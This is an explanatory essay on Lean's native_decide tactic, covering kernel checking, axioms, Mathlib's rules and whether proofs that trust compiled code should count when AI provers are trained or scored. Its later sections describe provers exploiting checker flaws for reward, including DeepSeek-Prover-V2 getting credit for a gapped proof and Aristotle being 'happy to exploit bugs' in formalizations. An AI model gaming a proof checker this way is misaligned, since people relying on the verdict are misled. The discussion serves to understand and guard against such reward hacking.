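# native_decide in Lean: whether proofs that trust compiled code should count when AI provers are trained and scored

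## How Lean checks a proof and what native_decide does instead

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant, in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Leonardo de Moura created it, and its users maintain a shared library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). AI provers, the systems that write Lean proofs on their own, already work at a larger scale. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines.

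People normally accept a Lean proof because the kernel, a small program inside Lean, has checked all of it. The tactic native_decide instead settles a statement by running compiled code and accepting the answer, and the kernel does not check the run. Mathematicians and AI developers disagree over whether such proofs should count as mathematics, and whether they should count when AI provers are trained or scored on benchmarks. Much of the disagreement depends on which program does which part of the work.

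### Proof terms and the kernel

Lean users usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction on n". Each tactic is a program that builds part of a proof term, a formal expression that contains the whole argument. The kernel checks this term, which users rarely write out themselves. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. For instance, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a function returns an integer.

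The kernel does only this check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, lists its parts: code that infers the type of a term, code that reduces terms (computes with them), a test for whether two terms are equal by definition, the rules for user-defined data types, and some optional shortcuts for numbers and strings. Lean's designers kept the kernel small so that people would have little to trust. Every tactic has to produce a term that passes the kernel, so Lean's developers can say that bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. If a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it. The same is true of a tactic script from an AI prover, however the prover found it.

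The kernel checks the proof, but it doesn't check whether the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of the claim that for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false and no proof of it should pass.

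The kernel can accept a wrong proof, because it is software and has had bugs. In version 4.34.0, from September 2026, the developers closed three ways to get a proof of False accepted. False is a contradiction, so every statement follows from it. Lean (2026) credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with reporting all three, which Selsam found with the company's internal models. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one, and de Moura urges users to run their projects through all of them. The kernel is part of what specialists call the trusted base, which means all the software and axioms that must be right for an accepted proof to be right.

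### Axioms, and how to list them

An axiom in Lean is a named constant whose statement is postulated rather than proved. The kernel checks that the statement is well formed and from then on treats the constant as a proof of it. Lean cannot check that an axiom is true, or even that it is consistent with the others. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual illustrates the danger with an axiom that states False, followed by a proof that 2 = 5, which the kernel accepts.

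Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three axioms, the standard axioms:

- propext: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- Classical.choice: from the bare fact that a type has at least one element, one may take an element of it. This is Lean's version of the axiom of choice.
- Quot.sound: when a relation holds between two elements, they become equal in the quotient by that relation. Mathematicians use this whenever they treat, say, 1/2 and 2/4 as one number.

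Users don't have to adopt the axiom of choice, but as the developers note in Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Mathlib and Lean's tactics use it as freely as working mathematicians do. Logicians also know fairly precisely how much Lean's axioms assume. Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when ZFC, the usual set theory, remains consistent after adding the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinities so large that ZFC alone can't prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved the finer result that Lean's type theory and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. So someone who trusts Lean's standard axioms is trusting assumptions that set theorists have studied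 for a long time.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems its proof cites. It also exposes unfinished proofs. When a user writes `sorry` to leave a gap, Lean fills it with an axiom named `sorryAx`, which then appears in the list for every result that depends on the gap. *Validating a Lean Proof*, another chapter of Lean's manual, advises running the command and checking that it reports only the standard axioms.

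### One small statement, with decide and decide +kernel

Some statements can be proved or disproved by routine calculation. For example, dividing 13 by each number from 2 to 12 settles whether it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. In Lean, a statement `p` is decidable when it comes with a procedure that ends in either a proof of `p` or a proof of its negation. This procedure is a value of type `Decidable p`, which evaluates to either `isTrue h`, where `h` is a proof of `p`, or `isFalse h`, where `h` is a proof of "not `p`".

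Lean assembles these procedures from smaller ones. The procedure for "k divides n" computes the remainder and compares it with 0. Lean also has procedures for "not" and "if … then", and one for "for every k below n" that tries each k in turn. It has none for "for every natural number", so it can't assemble a procedure for Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's home page defines a prime as a number larger than 1 with no trivial divisors (the code beside it makes clear that *non*-trivial ones are meant). For 13, the half that takes work is the absence of divisors:

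```lean
theorem no_divisor : ∀ k < 13, 1 < k → ¬ k ∣ 13 := by decide
```

In words: no k below 13 and above 1 divides 13. The tactic decide first finds the procedure for this statement. Then the elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what users type into terms for the kernel, evaluates it. If the result is isFalse, the user gets an error message that the proposition is false. If it is isTrue, decide passes the kernel a proof term that has, in outline, this form:

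```lean
of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true)
```

The first part is an ordinary library theorem that if decide p = true, then p holds. Here decide p is the procedure's answer, either true or false (the function shares its name with the tactic). The second part, Eq.refl true, is a proof that true = true. It also counts as a proof that decide p = true only if decide p reduces to true, which the kernel has to establish by computing. The kernel unfolds the procedure, reduces 13 mod 2 to 1, compares 1 with 0, goes on to 13 mod 3, and continues until it has reduced decide p to true.

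Logicians call this proof by reflection. The proof term stays short however many cases there are, because the kernel itself evaluates the procedure instead of checking a long chain of inferences. The proof needs no axioms beyond those already used by the procedure and the library theorems about it.

With `decide`, Lean evaluates the procedure twice, once in the elaborator and once in the kernel. The variant `decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's evaluation. This saves time, and it also helps when settings prevent the elaborator from unfolding some definitions, because the kernel ignores those settings. The kernel checks the same proof either way, so the trusted base is the same.

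### native_decide before Lean 4.29.0

The third option is native_decide, also written decide +native. Lean's compiler translates the procedure into executable code, the computer runs it, and the answer enters the proof through an axiom. Lean's developers have implemented that last step in two ways, and most writing about native_decide concerns the older one.

In the older form, the tactic defined a new Boolean constant, here aux, as decide p, and had the compiler produce code for it. The proof term then used a general axiom, Lean.ofReduceBool:

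```lean
axiom Lean.ofReduceBool (a b : Bool)
  (h : Lean.reduceBool a = b) : a = b
```

As a piece of mathematics this is almost empty. Lean.reduceBool is, in the developers' description, essentially the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Read that way, the axiom amounts to "if a = b, then a = b". Its force came from a special rule in the kernel. When the kernel had to reduce Lean.reduceBool aux, it did not unfold the definition of aux step by step. It called the compiled code for aux and put the resulting true or false in its place. The whole proof of the statement about 13 was, in outline:

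```lean
of_decide_eq_true (Lean.ofReduceBool aux true (Eq.refl true))
```

To accept this, the kernel had to confirm that Lean.reduceBool aux equals true. It did so by running the compiled code, which returned true. The eleven divisions ran as machine code, and the kernel did not check them with its own rules. Mario Carneiro, who built the standard set-theoretic model of Lean's type theory, wrote in a forum thread that native_decide "is just a wrapper around ofReduceBool" (Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*).

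A similar axiom, `Lean.ofReduceNat`, did the same for natural numbers, but hardly anyone could find a use for it. Inoue (2025) posted the question *where is `Lean.ofReduceNat` used?* on the same forum, and Carneiro replied that the Boolean version is always enough. If a function returns 37, for example, a tactic can run it first to get that value, then use `Lean.ofReduceBool` to establish the yes-or-no fact that the function's value equals 37.

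The old form required the kernel to have access to a working Lean compiler. Independent kernels, such as the Rust program nanoda, do not have one, so they could not check these proofs.

### The change in Lean 4.29.0

In February 2026, Joachim Breitner announced a different arrangement (Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*). He works on Lean at the Lean FRO, which de Moura co-founded to develop it. Request for comments (RFC) 12216 proposes the change, and pull request 12217 implements it. It reached users in version 4.29.0, released on 27 March 2026 (Lean (2026)).

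The new form moves the run out of the kernel and into the tactic. At its centre is a function that Lean's documentation lists as nativeEqTrue. It takes a Boolean expression with no free variables, compiles it, runs it and looks at the result. If the result is false, the tactic fails and nothing enters the logic. If the result is true, the function adds a new axiom which states that this one expression equals true. For the running example the axiom would look roughly like this:

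```lean
axiom no_divisor._native.native_decide.ax_1 :
  decide (∀ k < 13, 1 < k → ¬ k ∣ 13) = true
```

The proof of the theorem is then `of_decide_eq_true` applied to this axiom. The kernel checks that the axiom is a well-formed statement and that the theorem follows from it. It does not run any compiled code or evaluate the procedure.

Each native axiom covers a single computation, so a theorem that relies on three separate runs depends on three such axioms. Breitner's announcement shows the effect on a test theorem. Before the change, #print axioms listed the standard axioms together with Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler, a marker that recorded the dependence on the compiler. Afterwards, it listed bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5 instead of the last two, and a user can click that name to reach the tactic call that added the axiom. The developers kept the old machinery for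 a while as deprecated, then removed it in version 4.35.0, which Lean (2026) dates to 12 October. A project where Lean.ofReduceBool still appears is therefore using an older version.

This change makes the dependence on compiled code easier to see and trace, and any kernel can follow the part of the proof that surrounds the axiom. But no kernel checks the axiom itself, and the reason to believe it is still that somebody ran compiled code and it returned true. The trusted base of a native_decide proof still includes the compiler and every definition marked implemented_by, an attribute that tells the compiler to run a different function in the definition's place.

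If the compiled code ever disagrees with the logic, the whole system becomes inconsistent under both the old and new forms of native_decide. Suppose the kernel can prove b = false for some Boolean expression b, but the compiled code for b returns true. Then native_decide proves b = true, and the two results together give true = false, a contradiction from which every statement follows. In the old form, the contradiction came from a harmless-looking axiom combined with a special kernel rule. In the new form, the axiom itself is plainly false. This arguably makes the assumption more transparent, but it doesn't make the logic any safer.

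### Why anyone runs compiled code

native_decide is attractive because it is fast. In the manual, Lean's developers say only that native evaluation is "significantly more efficient" than reduction, but the way the two work suggests that it is orders of magnitude faster on heavy calculations. The kernel computes by rewriting symbolic expressions, which carry types and proofs along with the numbers. To try one divisor, it has to look up definitions, substitute arguments into them, build new expressions in memory and compare the results. The compiler erases types and propositional information when it produces executable code, according to Lean's textbook on theorem proving, so a test for divisibility becomes a division and a comparison, which take a few machine instructions inside a loop.

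The kernel has one shortcut, for arithmetic on whole numbers. It hands a sum such as 3 + 4 to a fast arithmetic library instead of counting up from zero. It has no such shortcut for the loops, lists and case distinctions around the arithmetic. In a May 2025 discussion on Lean's user forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Carneiro said of the kernel's algorithm, "It's not really optimized at all". This matters little for ordinary mathematics, where proofs consist mostly of inferences and contain little calculation. One of the new kernels, con-leche, checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and it executes about two thirds as many instructions as the official kernel. The lack of optimization becomes a problem when a single theorem rests on millions of computational steps.

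Sometimes the kernel cannot finish the evaluation at all. Many natural algorithms use well-founded recursion, in which a function calls itself on inputs that shrink in some sense that the author has to prove. To evaluate such a function the kernel must reduce the proofs as well, and it may get stuck. Mitra (2025), in *Proofs by computation*, called decide "impractical" for this kind of recursion. Axioms can cause a similar blockage, because an axiom has no definition for the kernel to unfold. Where the axiom sits inside a proof, compiled code runs straight past it, since the compiler generates no code for proofs. (Where Classical.choice supplies the data itself, there is no code to run, and native_decide is no help.)

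Compiled code can still be slow. The procedure for "for every k below n", the one in the example about 13, used to take quadratic time or overflow the stack when n was large. Lean's developers fixed this with a replacement for use at run time, and the release notes show it checking a statement about every number below 2,000,000. The kernel still uses the original definition, so the function that runs is different code from the function in the logic. The developers used the attribute csimp, which requires a proof that the two functions are equal. Another attribute, implemented_by, allows a replacement without such a proof.

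### bv_decide

The other main tactic that uses native evaluation is bv_decide, so people who have never typed native_decide may still depend on compiled code. It proves statements about bit vectors, the fixed-length strings of zeros and ones that processors compute with, which makes it popular for verifying software and hardware. A simple example, from a March 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), is that for one-bit vectors, if x < y and y < z, then x < z.

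The tactic translates the negation of the goal into a large formula of propositional logic, with one variable per bit, and passes it to a SAT solver. This external program searches for an assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula. If there is none, the goal holds. The solver also produces a certificate, a record of why no assignment works, which a checker written in Lean verifies. If the solver makes a mistake, the checker rejects the certificate, so the solver isn't part of the trusted base, as Kim Morrison pointed out in the thread under Breitner's announcement.

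But certificates can be very long, and evaluating the checker in the kernel would be slow. So bv_decide runs the checker as compiled code and records the answer as native_decide does, formerly through Lean.ofReduceBool and now through a native axiom. A policy of rejecting every proof with such an axiom therefore also excludes bv_decide proofs, even though their users only call a standard tactic and don't write their own procedure.

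### Lean's verdict as a reward

Developers also use Lean to train AI provers by reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a prover, the task is a formal statement and each attempt is a candidate proof. The score, called a proof-checking reward, can be as simple as 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. This reward is inexpensive and needs no human grader, and unlike with most ways of scoring an AI's reasoning, a wrong proof cannot earn it by sounding persuasive. But training pushes the model towards whatever the scoring program accepts, and developers can define acceptance differently. One may require only that the file compiles without errors, while another may also require every axiom in the proof to be on a fixed list, called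 an axiom allowlist. A proof by native_decide passes the first test but fails the second if the list holds only the standard axioms, so the same attempt can earn full reward from one developer and none from another. Over millions of attempts, the first test can push a prover towards using compiled code wherever that is the easiest way to get a proof accepted, including where the compiled code gives the wrong answer.

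## The case that a native_decide proof is not a formal proof

Many people who use Lean for mathematics do not count a native_decide proof as a formal proof, even if they believe the theorem. To them, a formal proof is a term that depends only on the standard axioms, so anyone can check it with an independent checker without knowing who wrote it or how. When compiled code settles a step, the term doesn't contain that step, so a reader has to trust the run or study the code.

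### A term that anyone can recheck

Joseph Myers gave the fullest version of this argument in July 2025. Myers is a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and has written Lean solutions to its problems for Mathlib's archive. Meiburg (2025), in *Harmonic*, had announced on Lean's user forum that the company Harmonic was releasing Lean proofs of that summer's IMO problems, and a reader noticed that some depended on Lean.ofReduceBool. Kim Morrison then checked the native_decide calls by hand and judged them correct.

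Myers considered the need for this review decisive. A proof that uses Lean.ofReduceBool can't go through lean4checker, a tool that replays a project's stored proofs through the kernel, so a person has to review the computation. Mathematicians check informal proofs this way, and the point of a formal proof is that nobody has to. Myers therefore gave a proof that needs manual review the status of an informal solution, even if nearly all of it is in Lean. His standard was "a properly typed term depending only on the three standard axioms", and he counted anything short of that as informal at best. His objection to manual review applied only to proofs, since somebody always has to read the statement.

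Myers applied the same standard to AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry prover, which has nothing to do with Lean's compiler. AlphaGeometry had solved an IMO problem the year before in a specialized, semi-formal language. Its solution relied on a diagram for facts such as the orientation of angles, and Myers classed it as informal too.

The strict view allows proof by computation. Moreira-Rosa (2025), in *About native_decide*, asked the forum whether an external checker can check a proof by `decide +kernel`. Eric Wieser, a Mathlib maintainer, answered that it should be able to, since the kernel is the part that external checkers implement. On this view, a proof that works through ten thousand cases is formal if the kernel evaluates them, but not if the computer runs the same procedure as compiled code. The objection to native_decide in the Equational Theories project, a large collaboration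 that Terence Tao started, was also practical. In Meiburg's (2025) thread, *idea*, Shreyas Srinivas explained that such proofs would not pass lean4checker, and that he preferred fixing the code to turning the checker off.

Lean has changed since Myers wrote. The native axioms in version 4.29.0 let an outside kernel check the rest of a native_decide proof, which weakens the argument's step about lean4checker. The conclusion still holds, because somebody has to decide whether the axiom is true. The proof could now be called a formal proof of a conditional statement, that the theorem holds if the computation comes out true.

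The value of such a conditional varies a lot, depending on how much of the argument the kernel has checked. If native_decide settles one small case in a long argument, the kernel has still checked most of the mathematics. But in one example in Lean's manual, native_decide proves that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The axiom is nearly the same statement as the theorem, so the kernel has checked almost nothing.

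### The comparison with sorry

Niels Voss, who maintains a list of Lean's pitfalls, had taken a stricter view in the same exchange. Voss's personal opinion was that in an adversarial context, people should treat Lean.ofReduceBool the same way as sorryAx, the axiom Lean puts in place of a missing proof.

Voss's reason was that Lean.ofReduceBool adds "an unbounded set of compiler extensions" to the trusted base. The set is unbounded because authors can use implemented_by in their own files to change what code runs, and people have proved False this way. Anyone who accepts the axiom is therefore trusting Lean's compiler and whatever the author has attached to it. If the author is hostile, a run that returned true is no evidence for the theorem, because Lean could have accepted a false one, as it can with sorryAx.

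In *Trusting native_decide*, Voss (2025) asked what it would take to trust the tactic rigorously. Mario Carneiro drew a similar parallel in the same thread. He called the compiler "unsound by design" and added that Lean's list of axioms is also inconsistent by design, since it includes sorryAx. Users can live with sorryAx because `#print axioms` shows which theorems depend on it. Carneiro wanted a similar list of the replacement functions used in each native run. He explained that a tool largely can't reconstruct such a list afterwards, because Lean's stored files contain the compiled result but no record of how the compiler produced it. A native axiom in the `#print axioms` output therefore shows that some code ran, but not which replacement functions it used.

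Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" among the malicious. A prover trained on Lean's verdicts is a danger to a weak check in much the same way as a person trying to cheat, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

Voss would still count a solution if replacing native_decide with `decide` or `decide +kernel` is enough to remove the axiom, because that edit is negligible. This exception seems reasonable, but it would have covered very little of what Harmonic submitted. By Meiburg's count, the proofs contained 16 calls to native_decide, and the only one he described as easy to replace proved that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements. The rest depended on functions that the kernel can't evaluate.

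### What Mathlib forbids, and how

Mathlib's maintainers don't accept native_decide in the library. The rule appears in *Linter against deprecated syntax*, the documentation for a linter (a program that flags unwanted code). It explains that the tactic trusts the entire compiler, which is large and complicated, so at present "it is probably possible to prove False using native_decide". The ban covers only Mathlib's own code. Lean itself ships with the tactic, and projects that build on Mathlib make their own rules, though they can switch on Mathlib's standard set of linters.

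In early May 2025 the ban still depended on human reviewers. Rute (2025), in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, asked which problems the library's automated checks would catch, and Yury Kudryashov replied that as far as he knew they did not cover axioms. Reviewers would decline any contribution that declared a new axiom, and they read the metaprogramming code in which someone might hide one. Kudryashov admitted that a contributor who set out to fool them might still succeed. Review was also an imperfect defence against native_decide, which in its old form relied on Lean.ofReduceBool, an axiom that came with Lean. A contributor could use the tactic without declaring an axiom, so a reviewer had to notice the tactic itself.

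On 29 May, Rothgang (2025), in *Linter for native_decide*, proposed automating the rule and posted an implementation, pull request 25297. The discussion was mostly about what the linter should look for. A syntax linter examines code as people type it, while an environment linter examines only the finished definitions and theorems, which Damiano Testa (2025), in the talk *Lint Together*, called "the final state". Testa asked whether it would be better to warn about the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool than about the tactic, assuming that native_decide only sometimes introduced that axiom. Kyle Miller answered that it always did.

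Miller took this as a reason to check only for the axiom, then partly changed his mind because a linter for the tactic would give contributors quick feedback, which could include the reason Mathlib doesn't allow the tactic. But the linter would have to recognize every way of writing it, including `decide +native` and an older form that sets the same option inside brackets. Wieser preferred to check axioms once across the whole library, since a separate check for each theorem would trace the same dependencies repeatedly. Julian Berman suggested an external kernel such as nanoda, which could recheck the proofs and enforce a list of permitted axioms at the same time.

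The thread ended without a decision, but Mathlib has since adopted both approaches. Its documentation lists an option called `linter.style.nativeDecide`, so the maintainers merged a syntax linter of the kind Rothgang proposed. It flags native_decide and `decide +native`, though Mathlib's developers warn that it may miss some uses of the bracketed form. They describe no check for bv_decide, which brings in the same kind of axiom. They call the linter an incentive "without being a ban", since a contributor can switch it off for a passage, and it is still up to reviewers to refuse the code. A flagged call would probably not reach the reviewers, because Kevin Buzzard mentioned in Rute's thread that Mathlib's automated tests fail when tactics leave messages in the output.

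By January 2026 Mathlib was also running a separate daily check of the whole library, using nanoda with an axiom allowlist. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, noticed that the list contained Lean.trustCompiler as well as the three standard axioms. Allowing it is harmless, because two definitions in Lean's core library mention it only so that `#print axioms` can track them, and for nanoda, which can't run compiled code, it asserts only that True is true. Lean.ofReduceBool was not on the list, so the check would catch a native_decide proof, as Hanson pointed out. The native axioms of later versions are not on the list either. Unlike the linter, this check doesn't depend on how the contributor spelled the tactic, and it should catch bv_decide as well. Because it runs only once a day, on the library itself, it may find an offending proof only after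 reviewers have accepted it.

An outside count provides further, but limited, evidence that Mathlib theorems do not rely on the compiler. Gonzalez (2026) reported in August that *gonzalgo*, a tool that traces where libraries use their axioms, found no reliance on the compiler in 437,429 Mathlib theorems. But the tool's documentation lists only Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.ofReduceNat as the axioms it looks for, and native_decide produces neither in Lean 4.32.1, the version used in Gonzalez's main study of Mathlib. A search for those two names could therefore return zero even if some of the theorems used native_decide.

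### Native evaluation as scaffolding

The strict view applies to finished proofs. Myers called native_decide a reasonable tool at the intermediate stages of writing a proof, "just like sorry", provided that it is gone from the final version. Jason Rute similarly suggested in Voss's thread that users treat the tactic's results as first approximations of the truth, then replace them with proofs by more trustworthy tactics. At this stage native_decide is better than sorry. Someone who writes sorry may spend days trying to prove a lemma that turns out to be false, whereas a successful native_decide run by an honest author gives good reason to think that the lemma can be proved.

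Alfredo Moreira-Rosa worked this way on a project that checks the dimensions of physical quantities. He used native_decide to prove an equivalence while he built an automated proof that the kernel could check, and had Lean display a warning wherever the temporary version was used. Within hours of asking the forum about the tactic, he replaced native_decide with the finished automated proof, which was about ten times slower.

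When native_decide is used as scaffolding, people may forget it is there or never have known. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion of what outsiders should have to show when they claim a famous result, Boris Alexeev mentioned having posted proofs that used native_decide "unknowingly". This can easily happen when an AI has written the proof and the person who posts it has only checked that Lean accepts it. The separate native axioms make the problem easier to fix, since `#print axioms` now in effect lists the computations that still need a real proof. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) set up a coding agent to help replace native_decide calls, and proposed treating a call as verified once another Lean proof establishes the same goal without it. Morrison thought the real solution was for AI provers to leave the tactic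 off by default.

Myers expected that tactics could eventually replace almost every use of native_decide that matters in mathematics. Such a tactic would follow the evaluation and build an ordinary proof term along the way. He conceded an exception for very large computations, such as checking a terabyte-sized certificate from a SAT solver. If native_decide proofs don't count as formal, a theorem that needs a computation of that size has no formal proof, and would presumably remain without one until someone found a shorter argument or built a faster kernel.

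### Is an unchecked computation a doubtful one?

One objection to the strict view is that a result isn't doubtful just because the kernel didn't check the computation behind it. An exchange on the forum could support this objection. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, asked why native_decide exists if it sometimes leads to false proofs. Buzzard replied that people can easily cheat with it, but they can also simply not cheat, and then it calculates accurately "in the same way that python is accurate without being formally verified". Morrison looked at Harmonic's calls and found them correct. Lean's developers describe the use of native evaluation inside honest tactics such as bv_decide as "generally trustworthy", because the code that has to be right is larger than the kernel but still fixed and vetted. Kernel checking can also fail. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*,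 the original repository behind one kernel bug also passed a week-old version of nanoda.

This objection works against some of what people say about native_decide. Mathlib's documentation, for example, uses the size of the compiler to argue about how likely a proof of False is, which is a claim about doubt. That claim applies much better to a file by an unknown author than to a careful call of bv_decide. Voss's comparison with sorryAx would also fail for the careful call, which is presumably why Voss limited it to adversarial settings.

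Myers's claim was about the proofs' status, not whether they were correct. He knew when he made it that Morrison had reviewed the calls and thought them right. If anything, Buzzard's comparison supports the claim, since mathematicians rely on Python calculations all the time and nobody calls them formal proofs. Buzzard keeps native_decide out of his project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, though he concedes that this is "very cheap" for him because the proof involves ideas more than calculation.

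The status matters because it determines who can check the proof. In Rute's thread on standards, Elliot Glazer described a referee who has no idea what to check when a paper leaves a technical lemma to Lean. If the proof is formal in Myers's sense, the referee needs to understand the statement, run a checker and look for three names in a list of axioms. If it uses native_decide, the referee needs an expert like Morrison, who has to use judgement. Morrison found that two of the Harmonic calls would trigger runtime errors and relied on the default values Lean substitutes in such cases, and described this as "True, but ... not reassuring." A different reviewer might have rejected those calls.

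A referee can rerun the code behind a native_decide proof, but the rerun would use the same compiler and replacement functions, so it would repeat any mistake they contain. By contrast, people have written several kernels independently, and a bug in one need not be in the others. I expect the strict view would lose much of its force if Lean had several independent ways of running compiled code. The remaining objection would be the requirement that proofs use only three particular axioms, which is partly a convention. Mathematicians often publish theorems that assume something extra, and other mathematicians accept this as long as the assumption is stated.

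Maintainers of a shared library have a further reason to be strict, even when nobody doubts the computation. A single native axiom in a basic Mathlib lemma would appear in the axiom lists of everything built on it. In Moreira-Rosa's thread, Weiyi Wang was relaxed about native_decide in personal projects but thought that a Mathlib maintainer had reason to be warier, because the suspicion that the tactic has let an error into the library is "contagious", even when it is unfounded.

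An informal solution can still earn marks. Human contestants at the IMO write only informal solutions, and coordinators like Myers award full marks to some of them every year. But coordinators read the solutions first, and nobody can read the millions of attempts that an AI prover makes in training.

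## The case for accepting native_decide proofs

Defenders of native_decide make different claims. Some think a native_decide proof is a good proof of a theorem with an assumption, as long as readers can see the assumption. Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, made the narrower claim that training an AI prover doesn't require a smaller trusted base. A few Lean users expect that compiled code will one day be trusted as much as the kernel, though they agree that it isn't yet.

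### A theorem with a stated assumption

Mathematicians already accept theorems that rest on computations nobody has checked by hand. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, needed a computer to check well over a thousand configurations, and most mathematicians came to accept it. A native_decide proof combines this kind of computation with a stated assumption, and mathematicians also tolerate stated assumptions.

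Lean 4.29.0 made this argument much stronger. In GasStationManager's December 2025 thread, Yaël Dillies described the older native_decide as an axiom scheme under which Lean trusts every non-Lean implementation of the functions a proof uses. That assumption is false in general. When Voss asked how confident Mario Carneiro was that the replacement functions in Lean's own core are consistent, Carneiro answered "it's definitely not". A proof that rests on a false assumption establishes nothing, so defenders had to argue that the compiler was wrong in general but right in this case, and the name Lean.ofReduceBool in a list of axioms couldn't express that. Each of the newer native axioms states only that one particular expression equals true, which may be correct even if the compiler is wrong about many others.

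Lean's developers have also discussed how to explain the assumption to readers. In reply to Breitner's announcement of the change, Kim Morrison asked for a note on each generated axiom telling users what they were trusting. Eric Wieser didn't want thousands of copies of the same note and suggested attaching it to one shared definition. Breitner thought both ideas were worth considering.

The cleanest way to state an assumption is to put it in the theorem. Kudryashov (2025), in *Discussion thread for Aristotle API*, had invited users of Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, to report its limitations, and in January 2026 one of them reported that it rejected a file with five axioms of the user's own. Kudryashov, who works for Harmonic and also maintains Mathlib, suggested turning the axioms into assumptions of the theorem. The same trick works for a computation:

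```lean
theorem no_divisor_if
    (h : decide (∀ k < 13, 1 < k → ¬ k ∣ 13) = true) :
    ∀ k < 13, 1 < k → ¬ k ∣ 13 := of_decide_eq_true h
```

This conditional proof needs no native axiom, any kernel can check it, and presumably even Joseph Myers would call it a formal proof. But it proves a different statement. If the benchmark problem is to prove that no number between 1 and 13 divides 13, then "none does, provided this computation returns true" doesn't solve it. A proof that uses a native axiom depends on the same condition, though the theorem's statement doesn't mention it. So the argument shows that a native_decide proof is respectable mathematics, but not why a benchmark should count it as a proof of the original statement.

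The argument also depends on people disclosing the assumption, which they don't always do. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) counts a problem as solved only when the system has a complete Lean proof "without gaps or unsound axioms like sorryAx". It describes the olympiad solutions as formally verified, although some depended on Lean.ofReduceBool, and its definition leaves open whether that axiom is unsound. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a later podcast interview, Achim explained that when people prove things in Lean "you end up relying on three axioms", and went through the standard ones. That is true of most Lean mathematics, but a listener would naturally assume it was also true of Harmonic's olympiad proofs. Few podcast listeners will run `#print axioms` on those proofs, which would show that some also rely on Lean.ofReduceBool.

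### Whose code the computer runs

Buzzard's comparison with Python was about people who don't cheat. Henrik Böving, a Lean developer, gave a more exact condition in the same thread. He called native_decide "perfectly fine" when someone writes a decision procedure and runs it at native speed "without allowing a third party to inject code" into the part they trust. He also disagreed that the tactic is mainly a way to run untrusted replacements, and said its main use is to run the same code several orders of magnitude faster.

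The tactic bv_decide meets this condition, because its certificate checker is part of Lean and the SAT solver contributes only data. With an AI prover, however, the third party writes the proof. A Lean file can contain new functions, new decision procedures and attributes that change what the compiler runs. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how much of the file the model may write. Aristotle's search component works inside a proof. According to *Aristotle*, each of its actions is a fragment of Lean code, such as one or more tactics, that tries to prove an existing goal. If the goal uses only library functions and the model can add only ordinary tactics, the compiled code comes from Lean and Mathlib, and Böving's condition more or less holds. The model can't easily introduce new bugs in that case, though it can still stumble on existing ones.

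The rest of Aristotle states its own lemmas, and for the olympiad it also wrote auxiliary definitions. Other provers write the whole proof at once. Banning implemented_by from their files would not be enough, because other attributes can have a similar effect, as Wieser pointed out when Meiburg suggested a version of native_decide with that restriction.

A model can exploit a flaw in a proof checker without intending an attack. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, argued that if a checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and will keep using it if this raises the reward. The thread followed an incident in which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got credit for a proof with a gap because of a flaw in the checks. GasStationManager examined the step and concluded that the missing claim was true, and Jason Rute thought the model might have taken the step for legitimate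 reasoning. Neither detail suggests an attack, but the checker still accepted an incomplete proof.

Kudryashov similarly warned users in October 2025 that Aristotle is "happy to exploit bugs in your formalizations". He added that a very short proof of a hard problem may mean that Aristotle has found a contradiction in the user's assumptions. If a model has learned to get goals accepted by any available means and can write its own definitions, Böving's condition fails unless something else restricts the code that the compiler runs.

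### Harmonic's defence of the tactic in training

Achim answered the complaints about Harmonic's olympiad proofs on 29 July 2025, in the thread where Meiburg had announced the proofs. He called native_decide "a very powerful tactic" and said the company was not eager to give it up. He wrote that Harmonic rarely found correctness problems with it, and that when they did, they reported them to the Lean FRO and updated Aristotle to avoid them. He thought Harmonic might be among the top reporters of such bugs. He said the company could turn the tactic off for any run, "with little reduction in performance", if an application needed a smaller trusted base, but he did not think reinforcement learning for reasoning needed one.

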